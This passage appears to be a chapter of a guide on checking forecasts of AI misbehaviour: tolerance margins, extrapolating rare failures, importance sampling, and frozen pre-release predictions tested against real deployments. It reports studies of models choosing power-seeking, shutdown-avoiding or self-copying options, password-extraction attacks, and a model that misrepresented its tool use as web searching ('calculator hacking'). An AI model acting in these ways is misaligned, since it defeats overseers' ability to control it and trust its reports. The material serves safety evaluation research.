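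### The 59-case rule

The team can avoid assuming a normal distribution by using the largest observed error as the limit. Using 59 independent groups gives 95% confidence that this limit covers at least 95% of future groups, as with the 59 calibration errors for conformal intervals. For 99% confidence in the same coverage, the team needs 90 groups. The ISO standard *Statistical interpretation of data* (2005) includes a method for normal distributions and a distribution-free method that assumes only that the quantity is continuous.

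With six groups, the rule gives very little. The largest of six errors covers 95% of future groups with only 26% confidence.

Nuclear engineers call the rule Wilks' formula. To check a reactor design, they can simulate an accident 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and compare the highest temperature with the permitted maximum. Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014) describe how the industry uses tolerance limits as the test statistic for safety decisions, often at the "95/95" level. The approach is popular because it is simple and suits existing regulation, according to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*.

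The rule gives a larger margin than necessary when the distribution is normal. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The formula with 59 runs gave 2.313, about 41% too high. For log10 errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin would be a factor of 4.9 instead of the 3.1 that a team would use if it knew the distribution exactly.

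Nuclear analysts can generate 59 independent cases by running a program, whereas an AI evaluator needs 59 models whose misbehaviour has been measured in the same way. Researchers have collected benchmark scores for that many models, but the loss-of-control study by Huang and colleagues had only 13. Even a test on six held-out AI models, though, checks the predictor against real behaviour. The 59 nuclear runs don't provide that check because they all use the same simulation and so can't reveal an error in its equations.

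### How the margin can be wrong

The factor of 13 assumes six independent errors. The best way to get them is to freeze the predictor and test it on six new AI models. A team that has only six models in total will use leave-one-out errors instead, but these are correlated, as all cross-validation errors are.

The effect is easiest to see with a simple predictor, the average log rate of the other five models. Each leave-one-out error is then 6/5 of the difference between that model's log rate and the average of all six. These errors always sum to zero, so an average error of zero is not evidence that the predictor is unbiased. They are also 20% too spread out, and a correct calculation would give a margin of 8.4 instead of 13. For more complicated predictors, the correlation could make the margin too wide or too narrow.

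Related AI models cause a more dangerous error. Suppose all six models come from one developer, and the prediction errors for any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The spread between the models doesn't include the error they share, so a measured standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to about 0.42 across developers. This raises the margin from 13 to about 37, which still doesn't account for the shared error in the average of the six.

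Six points also can't show whether the errors follow a normal distribution. This matters most for teams that want to cover nearly every future group. With a known standard deviation of 0.3, a margin that covers 99.9% of groups is a factor of 8.5 if the errors are normal, but 59 if they follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values.

The AI models may also be a mixture of ordinary and exceptional ones. If the predictor works similarly on nine models out of ten but fails completely on the tenth, a sample of six models has a 53% chance of containing no failures. The tolerance limit would then describe only the ordinary models and cover about 90% of all future ones, even if it looked wide. Large misses do happen in practice. One of the forecasts that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI was off by a factor of 21.

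A margin also applies only within the validated range. In O'Hagan's machine example, the line fitted to unlimited data for x between 0.1 and 4 is never wrong by more than about 0.09 units of work in that range. At x = 6 it is 0.39 too high, and at x = 20 it is 4.8 too high. A margin based on errors inside the range would be too small by a factor of four at x = 6 and of more than 50 at x = 20. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) points out that observed data alone usually cannot reveal a systematic bias that has not yet appeared in them. A team that has to predict outside the range should at least add the disagreement between plausible curves to its margin, and say that the wider margin no longer has 95% confidence.

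### When the margin is too wide to use

With a margin of 13 and a safety limit of 0.1%, the team can approve a release only if the predicted rate is below about 0.008%. Many safe releases would fail this test. If the team lowered the confidence level until the release passed, the margin would depend on the decision it was supposed to inform.

Testing the new AI model directly is sometimes better than using a predictor. About 3,000 independent runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the model's violation rate is below 0.1%, provided the runs resemble real use. This test needs no predictor, so it needs no margin for model error. For a limit of one violation in 100,000 runs, the same test would take about 300,000 runs, so a predictor with a wide margin could still be worthwhile.

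Improving the predictor can also help more than collecting more groups. Halving the standard deviation of the errors to 0.15 would reduce the margin with six groups from 13 to 3.6, which is smaller than the old predictor's margin would be with 60 groups. The team should calculate a margin for its baseline in the same way. If the baseline is the average rate of past AI models and it needs a margin of only 12, the predictor has not made the safety decision any easier.

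### Engineering safety factors

Engineers usually call such an allowance a *safety factor*. For a bolt, it is the load at which the bolt would break divided by the largest load it should carry. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks and ways to manage them, proposes that developers of general-purpose AI demonstrate a similar margin. It cites factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures.

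The catalogue defines the margin for AI as the distance between the current version of a model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities or failures. Developers would track it with component tasks, which are steps towards a dangerous task, or with easier substitutes called proxy tasks. If a dangerous model would complete 60% of the component tasks and the current one completes 40%, the margin is 20 percentage points. The catalogue does not specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it.

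Copying the engineers' factor of 4 would not give an AI predictor the same protection, because the evidence behind the two margins differs greatly. An engineer can break many bolts from the same production process, measure how much their strength varies, calculate the load, and draw on records of earlier structures. A factor of 4 is generous if strength varies by a few per cent. But if an AI predictor's errors have a spread of 0.3 in log₁₀ units, about one new group in 45 would exceed that factor, even if the team knew the spread exactly.

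The margin on component tasks depends on test scores and on someone's judgement of what score would be dangerous. To say what a 20-point margin means for safety, a team must know how scores on those tasks relate to real failures, and any estimate of that relation is itself a predictor that needs testing on held-out data. A tolerance limit has firmer statistical support, but it covers only the behaviour the team measured. Gipiškis and colleagues want their margin partly for general-purpose models whose capabilities and risks may still be unknown at deployment, and past prediction errors on known behaviours give no information about those unknowns.

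Gipiškis and colleagues note that where a large safety factor is impractical, engineers may instead inspect the structure more often, add controls to the manufacturing process, or assume worse conditions than they expect. An AI developer whose predictor needs a margin of 13 could similarly release the model to a small group first, have people check a sample of its runs, and widen access only while the measured violation rate stays below the limit.

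## Forecasting failures too rare for the test set

Having people check a sample of runs works only for failures common enough to turn up in the sample. If a chatbot handles a million queries a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000, it gives about ten such answers daily. A test of 1,000 queries would still have a 99% chance of finding none.

### The limit of counting

After n independent tests without a failure, the one-sided 95% limit is the rate θ that solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, as in the earlier example of a probe that caught all 30 violations. When n is large, the answer is very close to

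θ = 3/n

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3 (all logarithms in this section are natural unless marked otherwise). A clean test of 1,000 queries therefore shows that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million queries. To show that a million queries should produce less than one failure on average, a team would need three million clean tests. By this method, the test always has to be three times as large as the deployment. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

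Counting failures also discards information, because a query that draws a harmful answer once in 200 attempts will usually pass a single test, just as a query that never draws one will. Jones and colleagues' method uses the difference in how likely these queries are to draw a harmful answer.

### From risk scores to a forecast

The method starts from each query's *elicitation probability* p, the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. With m test queries, a team can make a forecast as follows:

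1. Estimate p for every query. The team can compute the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer, or sample many answers and count the harmful ones.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). A p of 1% becomes −1.53, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%.
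3. Rank the scores and estimate the *survival* S of each, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. The usual estimate for the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores only.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve the line for ψ, and convert the result back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the line log S = −2ψ − 10.

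| Rarity of the query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | −1.55 | 0.9% |
| One in 10,000 | −0.39 | 23% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.76 | 63% |
| One in a million | 1.91 | 86% |

The riskiest query in the test would draw a harmful answer less than once in 100 attempts, but the riskiest in a million would do so most of the time. If p is the riskiest query's probability of drawing a harmful answer, then on this line −log p falls by a factor of √10 with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues found this power law in their data.

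The same line also predicts how many queries are dangerous. A p of 50% corresponds to a survival of about one in 46,000, so a million queries should include about 22 that produce a harmful answer at least half the time.

The team averages p over all queries to predict the total number of failures when each query gets one answer. With t = −log p, the line is S = e⁻¹⁰t², and the average of p = e⁻ᵗ is 2e⁻¹⁰, or about 9 failures per 100,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would have a 91% chance of finding no failures. About 95% of the expected failures come from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the part of the line that extends beyond the test.

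### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and on misaligned actions. For misuse, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out harmful information. The target systems were two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. For misaligned actions, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the worse of two options in questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself.

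The researchers made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared most of them with actual results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, while their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average absolute error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

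| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: p of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: p of the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts with p above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

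The line clearly beat the baseline, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues came within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Over a wider range of sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average errors imply that the rest missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The error of only 0.06 for misaligned actions partly reflects high probabilities, because a forecast of 80% can't be ten times too low.

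Much of the error came from the choice of test queries. For misuse, averaging forecasts of the share of dangerous queries over many random test sets halved the error from 0.8 to 0.4. A team usually has only one test set, so it can't do this. Forecasts of the riskiest misuse query also improved with more test queries. At a deployment size of 10,000, the average error fell from 2.2 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

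Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched for a telltale keyword. The forecast's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest p in the test. When no test query had a p above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

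The longest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this.

### Two assumptions

One assumption is that the tail is *log-linear*, meaning that log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extreme-value theory provides some support for this. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws from the same distribution tends towards one of three families of distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a log-linear tail. But the theorem doesn't determine which family applies to a given model or how many queries are enough. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how language models improve with training, an argument they present as intuition rather than proof.

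A curved tail makes the forecast wrong even with perfect measurements. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores would forecast 78% for the one-in-a-million query, when the true value would be 62%. The forecast is too high because this tail falls faster than a straight line. A tail that falls more slowly would make the forecast too low, which is more dangerous.

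The method also assumes that the test set contains the kinds of query that will be riskiest in use. Suppose ordinary queries follow the line log S = −2ψ − 16, so the riskiest in a million has a p of 5% and the forecast is 0.2 failures per million queries. Suppose also that one query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that succeeds 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including no query that uses the trick. The line would then fit the scores perfectly, and the trick would be undetectable from them. A million real queries would include about 50 uses of the trick and 45 failures from it, about 200 times the forecast.

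### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error of such a forecast into parts. If the error is the forecast score minus the highest score in deployment, then

error = T + C − G + remainder

T is noise from randomly sampling the test and deployment queries. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how quickly scores rise in the tail. C comes from curvature in the tail and can have either sign. G is the effect of a rare, risky kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test set, and it always lowers the forecast. The remainder is small for some tails but can be large when the scores have an upper limit.

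The noise biases the forecast. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its rarity, averaged on a log scale, is one in 1,780. The lower-ranked scores are off by less, so the fitted line rises too steeply with rarity and the forecast tends to be too high. This probably helps explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts for the riskiest query were underestimates. Better estimates of rarity can remove the bias but not the random variation.

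The tendency to overestimate, which might have provided a safety margin, disappeared on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, then used the scores of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability in larger samples. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Every model's forecast was too low at some of the larger sample sizes. At each model's worst size, the median ratio of the true highest probability to the forecast, over 200 random draws, ranged from 5 to 246 across the models. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

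Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and an offensive first word is a weak measure of harm. With larger tests, forecasts for some other scores on WildChat prompts were too high on average. For one model's offensive-word score, forecasts for deployments ten times larger than the test were too low on average from 1,000 prompts but too high from 5,000 or 25,000. A team therefore can't correct its forecasts with a fixed factor taken from another study.

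### Changing the model to suit the forecast

If a model's scores on common queries contain little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common queries can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the forecaster fixed and fine-tune the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small fit set and a large mock deployment. They use the fit set to forecast the highest scores in the mock deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

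They tested this in two main settings, both designed so that the original forecast would usually be too low. In the password game, a small language model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters) has a secret password in its instructions, and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks optimised against the model, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contains none. In the other setting, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps.

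On passwords not used in training, fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The forecast probability was typically off by a factor of 1.8, down from 57. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. On new grid layouts, the same method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to improve the agent's performance cut it by a factor of 15. The method beat ordinary training only after the researchers also corrected both forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26. In both settings, the forecasts extrapolated to deployments only about 20 times larger than the fit set.

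A model could become predictable by becoming reliably bad, as happened in an early version of the password game. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main safeguard is a filter on the training signal that allows an adjustment only if it would lower the risk score of the input it comes from. Because all inputs share the same model, an adjustment for one can still raise the score of another, so the researchers also measured the risk after training. With the filter and a new random split at every step, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

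That figure is the model's probability of giving the password as its first word, and training on a score can make it a worse measure of harm. A model might learn to reveal the password later in its reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from versions of a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word, and the fine-tuned version leaked it in none. If the replies were independent, the 3/n rule would put the fine-tuned version's leak rate below about 0.04% on those prompts, but many replies came from the same prompt, so the true limit is higher. The result is good evidence that the model didn't simply learn to leak the password later, but it can't confirm a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude.

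Fine-tuning can also damage the model. In the first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied to the wrong position in the reply. The forecasts improved greatly, but in the models the researchers checked, most replies to ordinary questions were strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. They then developed a version that limits how far training can move the scores from their original values. This version cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on WildChat, and on WildChat the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

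Changing the model can be reasonable, because the shape of the tail is a real property of the model and training that straightens it can make a forecast more accurate, not just make it look more accurate. In the password game, the improvement also carried over to five forecasting methods that were not used in training. But the fine-tuned model is a new target system, so a team has to repeat its other safety tests, including some measures that were not used in training. The training also needs examples of the rare, risky inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new inputs of the kinds used in training, so their results don't show that it would make an unknown kind of attack predictable.

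### Importance sampling

Instead of extrapolating from near-failures, a team can make real failures more common in the test and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If real queries x have probability P(x) and the team samples from a different distribution Q(x), the true failure rate is the average over the team's samples of

[P(x) / Q(x)] × (1 if x causes a failure, 0 if not)

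Suppose one real query in a million causes a failure, and the team finds a distribution that makes every such query 10,000 times as likely. About 1% of samples from that distribution will fail, so the team would see about 100 failures in 10,000 samples. Weighting each failure by 1/10,000 gives the correct estimate of one in a million. Without this technique, the team would need 100 million samples to see 100 failures.

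*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on tiny language models with one to four layers. Each method used up to 65,536 runs of the model to estimate the probability that a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which the researchers established with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling did better than *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extends its tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling.

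Importance sampling requires the team to know P(x), the probability of each query x in real use. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they generated each token independently from a known list, but nobody has a formula for real users' queries. The team must also be able to find the failures. If its search misses a whole class of them, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest events the search often finds nothing and the estimate is exactly zero.

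The scoring used by Wu and Hilton doesn't allow estimates of zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that a team facing a real rare failure wouldn't have those probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets evaluators set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their method had less bias and usually scored better when both kinds of error counted about equally, but a rival method that tends to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalised much more. A team should therefore decide how to weigh underestimates against overestimates before it compares methods.

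Their method is a form of *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance and each starting from the cases that passed the step before. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model, but they repeatedly shift computation towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. These methods are new, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as "still in its infancy".

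Importance sampling and splitting both work by producing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this may itself be dangerous when the failures are severe. A team can safely collect harmful text in a sealed test, but it should be more careful with an agent that has access to real systems.

### Guaranteed limits for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. Sampling answers and applying the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a valid upper limit on this probability, but if no sampled answer is harmful, the lower limit is zero. The limits apply only to the settings tested. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7 but gave four at 1.0, where its choice of words is more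 random.

Their method can produce a lower limit above zero on the probability of harm even when harmful answers are extremely rare. All possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a search finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 0.01% and 0.003%, the total probability of harm is at least 0.013%. To find such answers quickly, the researchers steer the search with a direction in the model's activations associated with harmful replies. The limit remains valid even if the steering is poor, though it is less useful, because the search adds up only probabilities that the original model assigns.

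A lower limit of this kind can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, and it provides no information about other prompts. It is also only as reliable as the classifier used to identify harmful answers.

| Method | What it provides | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | An upper limit on the failure rate | Test queries resemble real ones | About 3/θ clean tests to show a rate below θ |
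| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | An estimate for the riskiest queries in a larger deployment | A log-linear tail and a test set with the dangerous kinds of query | A risk score for every test query, which may take hundreds of samples each |
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | An estimate of the failure rate | Known query probabilities and a search that finds the failures | Building the search and causing many failures |
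| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | A guaranteed lower limit for one prompt | Access to token probabilities and a reliable classifier | A new search for every prompt |

For a team preparing a release, the tail forecast is usually the most practical of these methods for forecasting beyond the test set, since it needs no formula for user behaviour and no actual failures. It also needs the most checking, because neither of its assumptions is guaranteed to hold.

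### Checking a tail forecast with mock deployments

Suppose a team has risk scores for 10,000 queries and wants to forecast the riskiest query in a million, a hundredfold extrapolation. It can rehearse the forecast on the data it already has:

1. Fix the risk score, the number of top scores in the fit and the formula for survival before looking at any errors.
2. Remove near-duplicates, then draw 100 queries at random as the fit set. The other 9,900 are the mock deployment.
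3. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the fit set, and forecast the highest p in the mock deployment.
4. Record the error as log₁₀(actual p / forecast p), so a positive error is an underestimate.
5. Repeat with 200 random splits, and report the median error, the share of underestimates and the size of the worst ones. Do the same for a baseline, such as the highest p in the fit set.
6. Repeat with larger fit sets, for example forecasting from 1,000 queries to 9,000. If the errors turn increasingly positive as the fit set grows, the real forecast is probably too low.

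The 200 errors are far from independent. The riskiest of the 10,000 queries is in the mock deployment in 99% of the splits, so nearly every forecast has the same target. The splits show how much the forecast depends on which queries the team tested, but they provide little more than one example of a deployment. Jones and colleagues avoided the overlap by dividing their queries into separate pairs of test and deployment sets. The team could make nine such pairs, each with 100 test queries and 1,000 deployment queries, but the extrapolation would be shorter. Even 100,000 queries are enough for only one pair with a deployment set of 90,000.

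Random splits also give both sets the same mix of queries, so the team should hold out whole kinds of query too, for example by putting every query with one style of jailbreak in the mock deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum did something similar in the password game. They drew the fit sets only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployments from the other families. Before any fine-tuning, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, so the typical error in probability grew from a factor of 57 to about 5,000. The forecast was too low for 67 of 70 combinations of password and training run.

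No split of the 10,000 queries can show whether the tail stays straight beyond them. The rehearsal only covers rates down to one in 10,000, while the real forecast depends on the tail between one in 10,000 and one in a million. A margin based on the rehearsal errors would not cover errors from that range.

Splitting also can't reveal mistakes in the scores. Tail forecasts are unusually sensitive to these mistakes because the fit uses only the top ten scores, and a query can reach the top ten because a classifier mislabelled its answers. Someone should read the answers behind those ten scores before the team relies on the fitted line.

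Finally, some kinds of query may be missing from all 10,000. By the 3/n rule, a kind that never appears could make up 0.03% of real use, or 300 queries in a million. Attackers who learn what works will make it more common. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to score queries after release and updating the forecast as they arrive. The team could then notice a new kind of query once people start to use it, though possibly not before it has caused harm.

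## Testing a frozen prediction on a new release

Once an AI model is in use, its developer can measure how often it misbehaves and compare that rate with the prediction. This is the strongest test of a predictor, provided the team fixed the prediction before anyone saw the outcome. Even a hold-out by date is weaker, because the people who design the test usually know the later results.

A team that knows the results may choose an analysis that favours its predictor. It can drop a noisy category, change the scoring method or move a cut-off date, and each choice may seem reasonable. Suppose a predictor has no skill and the team could analyse the data in five independent ways, each with a 5% chance of making it look successful. At least one will do so 23% of the time. Readers can't correct for this when the team reports only the analysis it kept. A frozen prediction allows only one analysis,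 so the chance stays at 5%.

A new release also brings changes that the team didn't think to hold out, such as users finding new uses for the product. But one release counts as only one new group, however many conversations the team measures.

### What to freeze

Before the release, the team should write down and date everything that could affect the result:

| What to freeze | What could go wrong otherwise |
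|---|---|
| The predictor, with its code, prompts and fitted weights | The team improves it after seeing where it failed |
| The grader that labels the outcomes, with its version and threshold | A stricter grader raises the measured rate although the behaviour is the same |
| The categories of behaviour | Merging two categories hides a failure in one of them |
| The dates, the type of use and the number of cases to measure | The team stops measuring when the results look good |
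| The score and the statistical test | The team picks whichever score makes the predictor look best |
| The baselines, with their actual values | A mistake in a baseline decides the comparison |
| The result that would count as failure | The team finds an excuse for any result |

The criterion for failure needs numbers. For example, the team might count the predictor as having failed if its log score is worse than the score from using the previous release's rates as the prediction, or if any measured rate is more than five times the predicted rate. The team should also write down what it will do if the predictor fails.

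The team can prove when it made its prediction by filing it in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework. A company that wants to keep its forecasts private until launch can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Ideally, someone outside the forecasting team measures the outcomes.

### GovAI's proposal

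Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggested a role for such predictions in regulation. The essay, which the research organisation GovAI published in 2024, proposes *prediction evaluations*, in which people predict an AI model's results on tests they have not run. In a hypothetical licensing system, one could work as follows:

1. A developer submits a model with the results of its own evaluations.
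2. The regulator builds a second set of tests of the same kind, with more varied inputs.
3. The developer's staff read a detailed description of the new tests in a monitored environment where they can't run them.
4. For each test, they predict whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the actual results.

If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block the release.

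The proposal assumes that a developer that can predict the results of further tests can probably also predict real use. Failure is more informative than success here. A developer that can't predict the results of tests it has read about in detail is unlikely to predict what millions of users will do with the model, but one that succeeds may still be wrong about real use, because both sets of tests may differ from it in the same way.

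Chance is also a poor standard when most answers are the same, because always giving the most common answer beats it easily. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. A regulator might want to penalise underestimates of dangerous capabilities more heavily than overestimates, but developers could then overestimate everything. To prevent this, Chan proposes judging the reasoning as well as the prediction, or penalising consistent overestimation. Asking for probabilities and scoring them with the log score would also help.

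Chan also raises the objection that a developer could run the additional tests and skip the predictions. That is reasonable if the tests cover the conditions that matter. Predictions are more useful for conditions that nobody can test before release.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues compares forecasts with real use directly. For GPT-5.4, the method worked as follows:

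1. Take conversations that users had with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and remove identifying information.
2. Delete the last reply in each conversation and have GPT-5.4 write a new one.
3. Have automated graders check the new replies for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine concern misalignment or awareness of being in a test, such as inventing facts.
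4. Turn the count for each category into a forecast. If K of N replies have the behaviour, the forecast is (K + 0.5)/(N + 1), which is never exactly zero.
5. After release, grade about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from a two-week window that starts a week after launch.

The study covers four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

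The simulation runs the new model instead of fitting a relation to past results, so it is not a learned predictor. The study's learned predictor is one of its baselines, the log-scale line from difficult prompts to real use described earlier. The researchers fitted a separate line for each of nine categories, using three earlier models.

Such a line's forecast can be far off, as it was for non-violent wrongdoing. The three earlier models gave unsafe replies to between 7.7% and 16.3% of the difficult prompts, but GPT-5.4 gave none, so the line had to extend far below its data. It forecast 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, while the simulation forecast 12.0 and the measured rate was 11.4.

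### How well the forecasts did

In 13 cases, a category's rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the change in the unsafe rate on difficult prompts predicted it correctly in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for difficult prompts were in extremism, where every model had an unsafe rate of zero on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Over all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

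The 92% describes cases selected by their outcome, which a developer doesn't know before release. The developer needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. By the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least a factor of 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those 12, and the actual change reached a factor of 1.5 in seven. A forecast of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't reliably predict how large the change will be.

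The researchers also registered two comparisons using the log score. They expected the simulation to beat the previous release's rates over all 20 categories and to beat the fitted lines over nine. For each category, they calculated the difference between the two scores. If both forecasts were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so they tried every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the simulation does at least as well as it did with the actual signs.

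| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the previous rates | p-value against the fitted lines |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the researchers saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made the simulation more realistic between the first two versions, after GPT-5.4's release. They had not yet seen the outcomes, so the April forecasts are still much better evidence than a retrospective fit. But the forecasts were made after the release, and the only version from before it supports neither hypothesis.

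After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. An error in their code had weakened the fitted lines. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse. They corrected both, although this made their method compare less well with the baselines, and they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The mistakes show why a team should have someone else check the baselines before freezing them.

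The third registered hypothesis was that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in more than 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, the expected number of examples in the sample is about 20 for each type. This gives a 95% chance of finding every new type above the threshold, under the researchers' assumptions that there were at most ten new types and that their search would find any type with at least ten examples in the sample. They found no new type in GPT-5.4.

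That conclusion depends on the search missing nothing, and there is little evidence that it misses nothing beyond one earlier success. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers' automated audit found this behaviour in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so running it before release would have revealed the problem.

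### Why a high correlation was not enough

On a log scale, the final published forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the measured rates, even though they were no more accurate than the previous release's rates. Both can be true because the categories differ far more from one another than each changes between releases. For GPT-5.4, the measured rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for evaluation awareness to 322 for fabricated facts. Any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will have a high correlation.

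Using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged to forecast GPT-5.4's already gives a correlation of 0.87. The simulation's forecasts are off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 1.80 for the unchanged rates. Reporting only the correlation would have hidden how little the simulation added on average.

The unchanged rates are hard to beat because most categories change little. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one release to the next. Larger changes were more common between releases, though, and these are the changes a developer most wants to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation clearly beat both baselines in categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But this selection excludes every case in which the unchanged rates were nearly right, so they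 are always wrong by at least that much.

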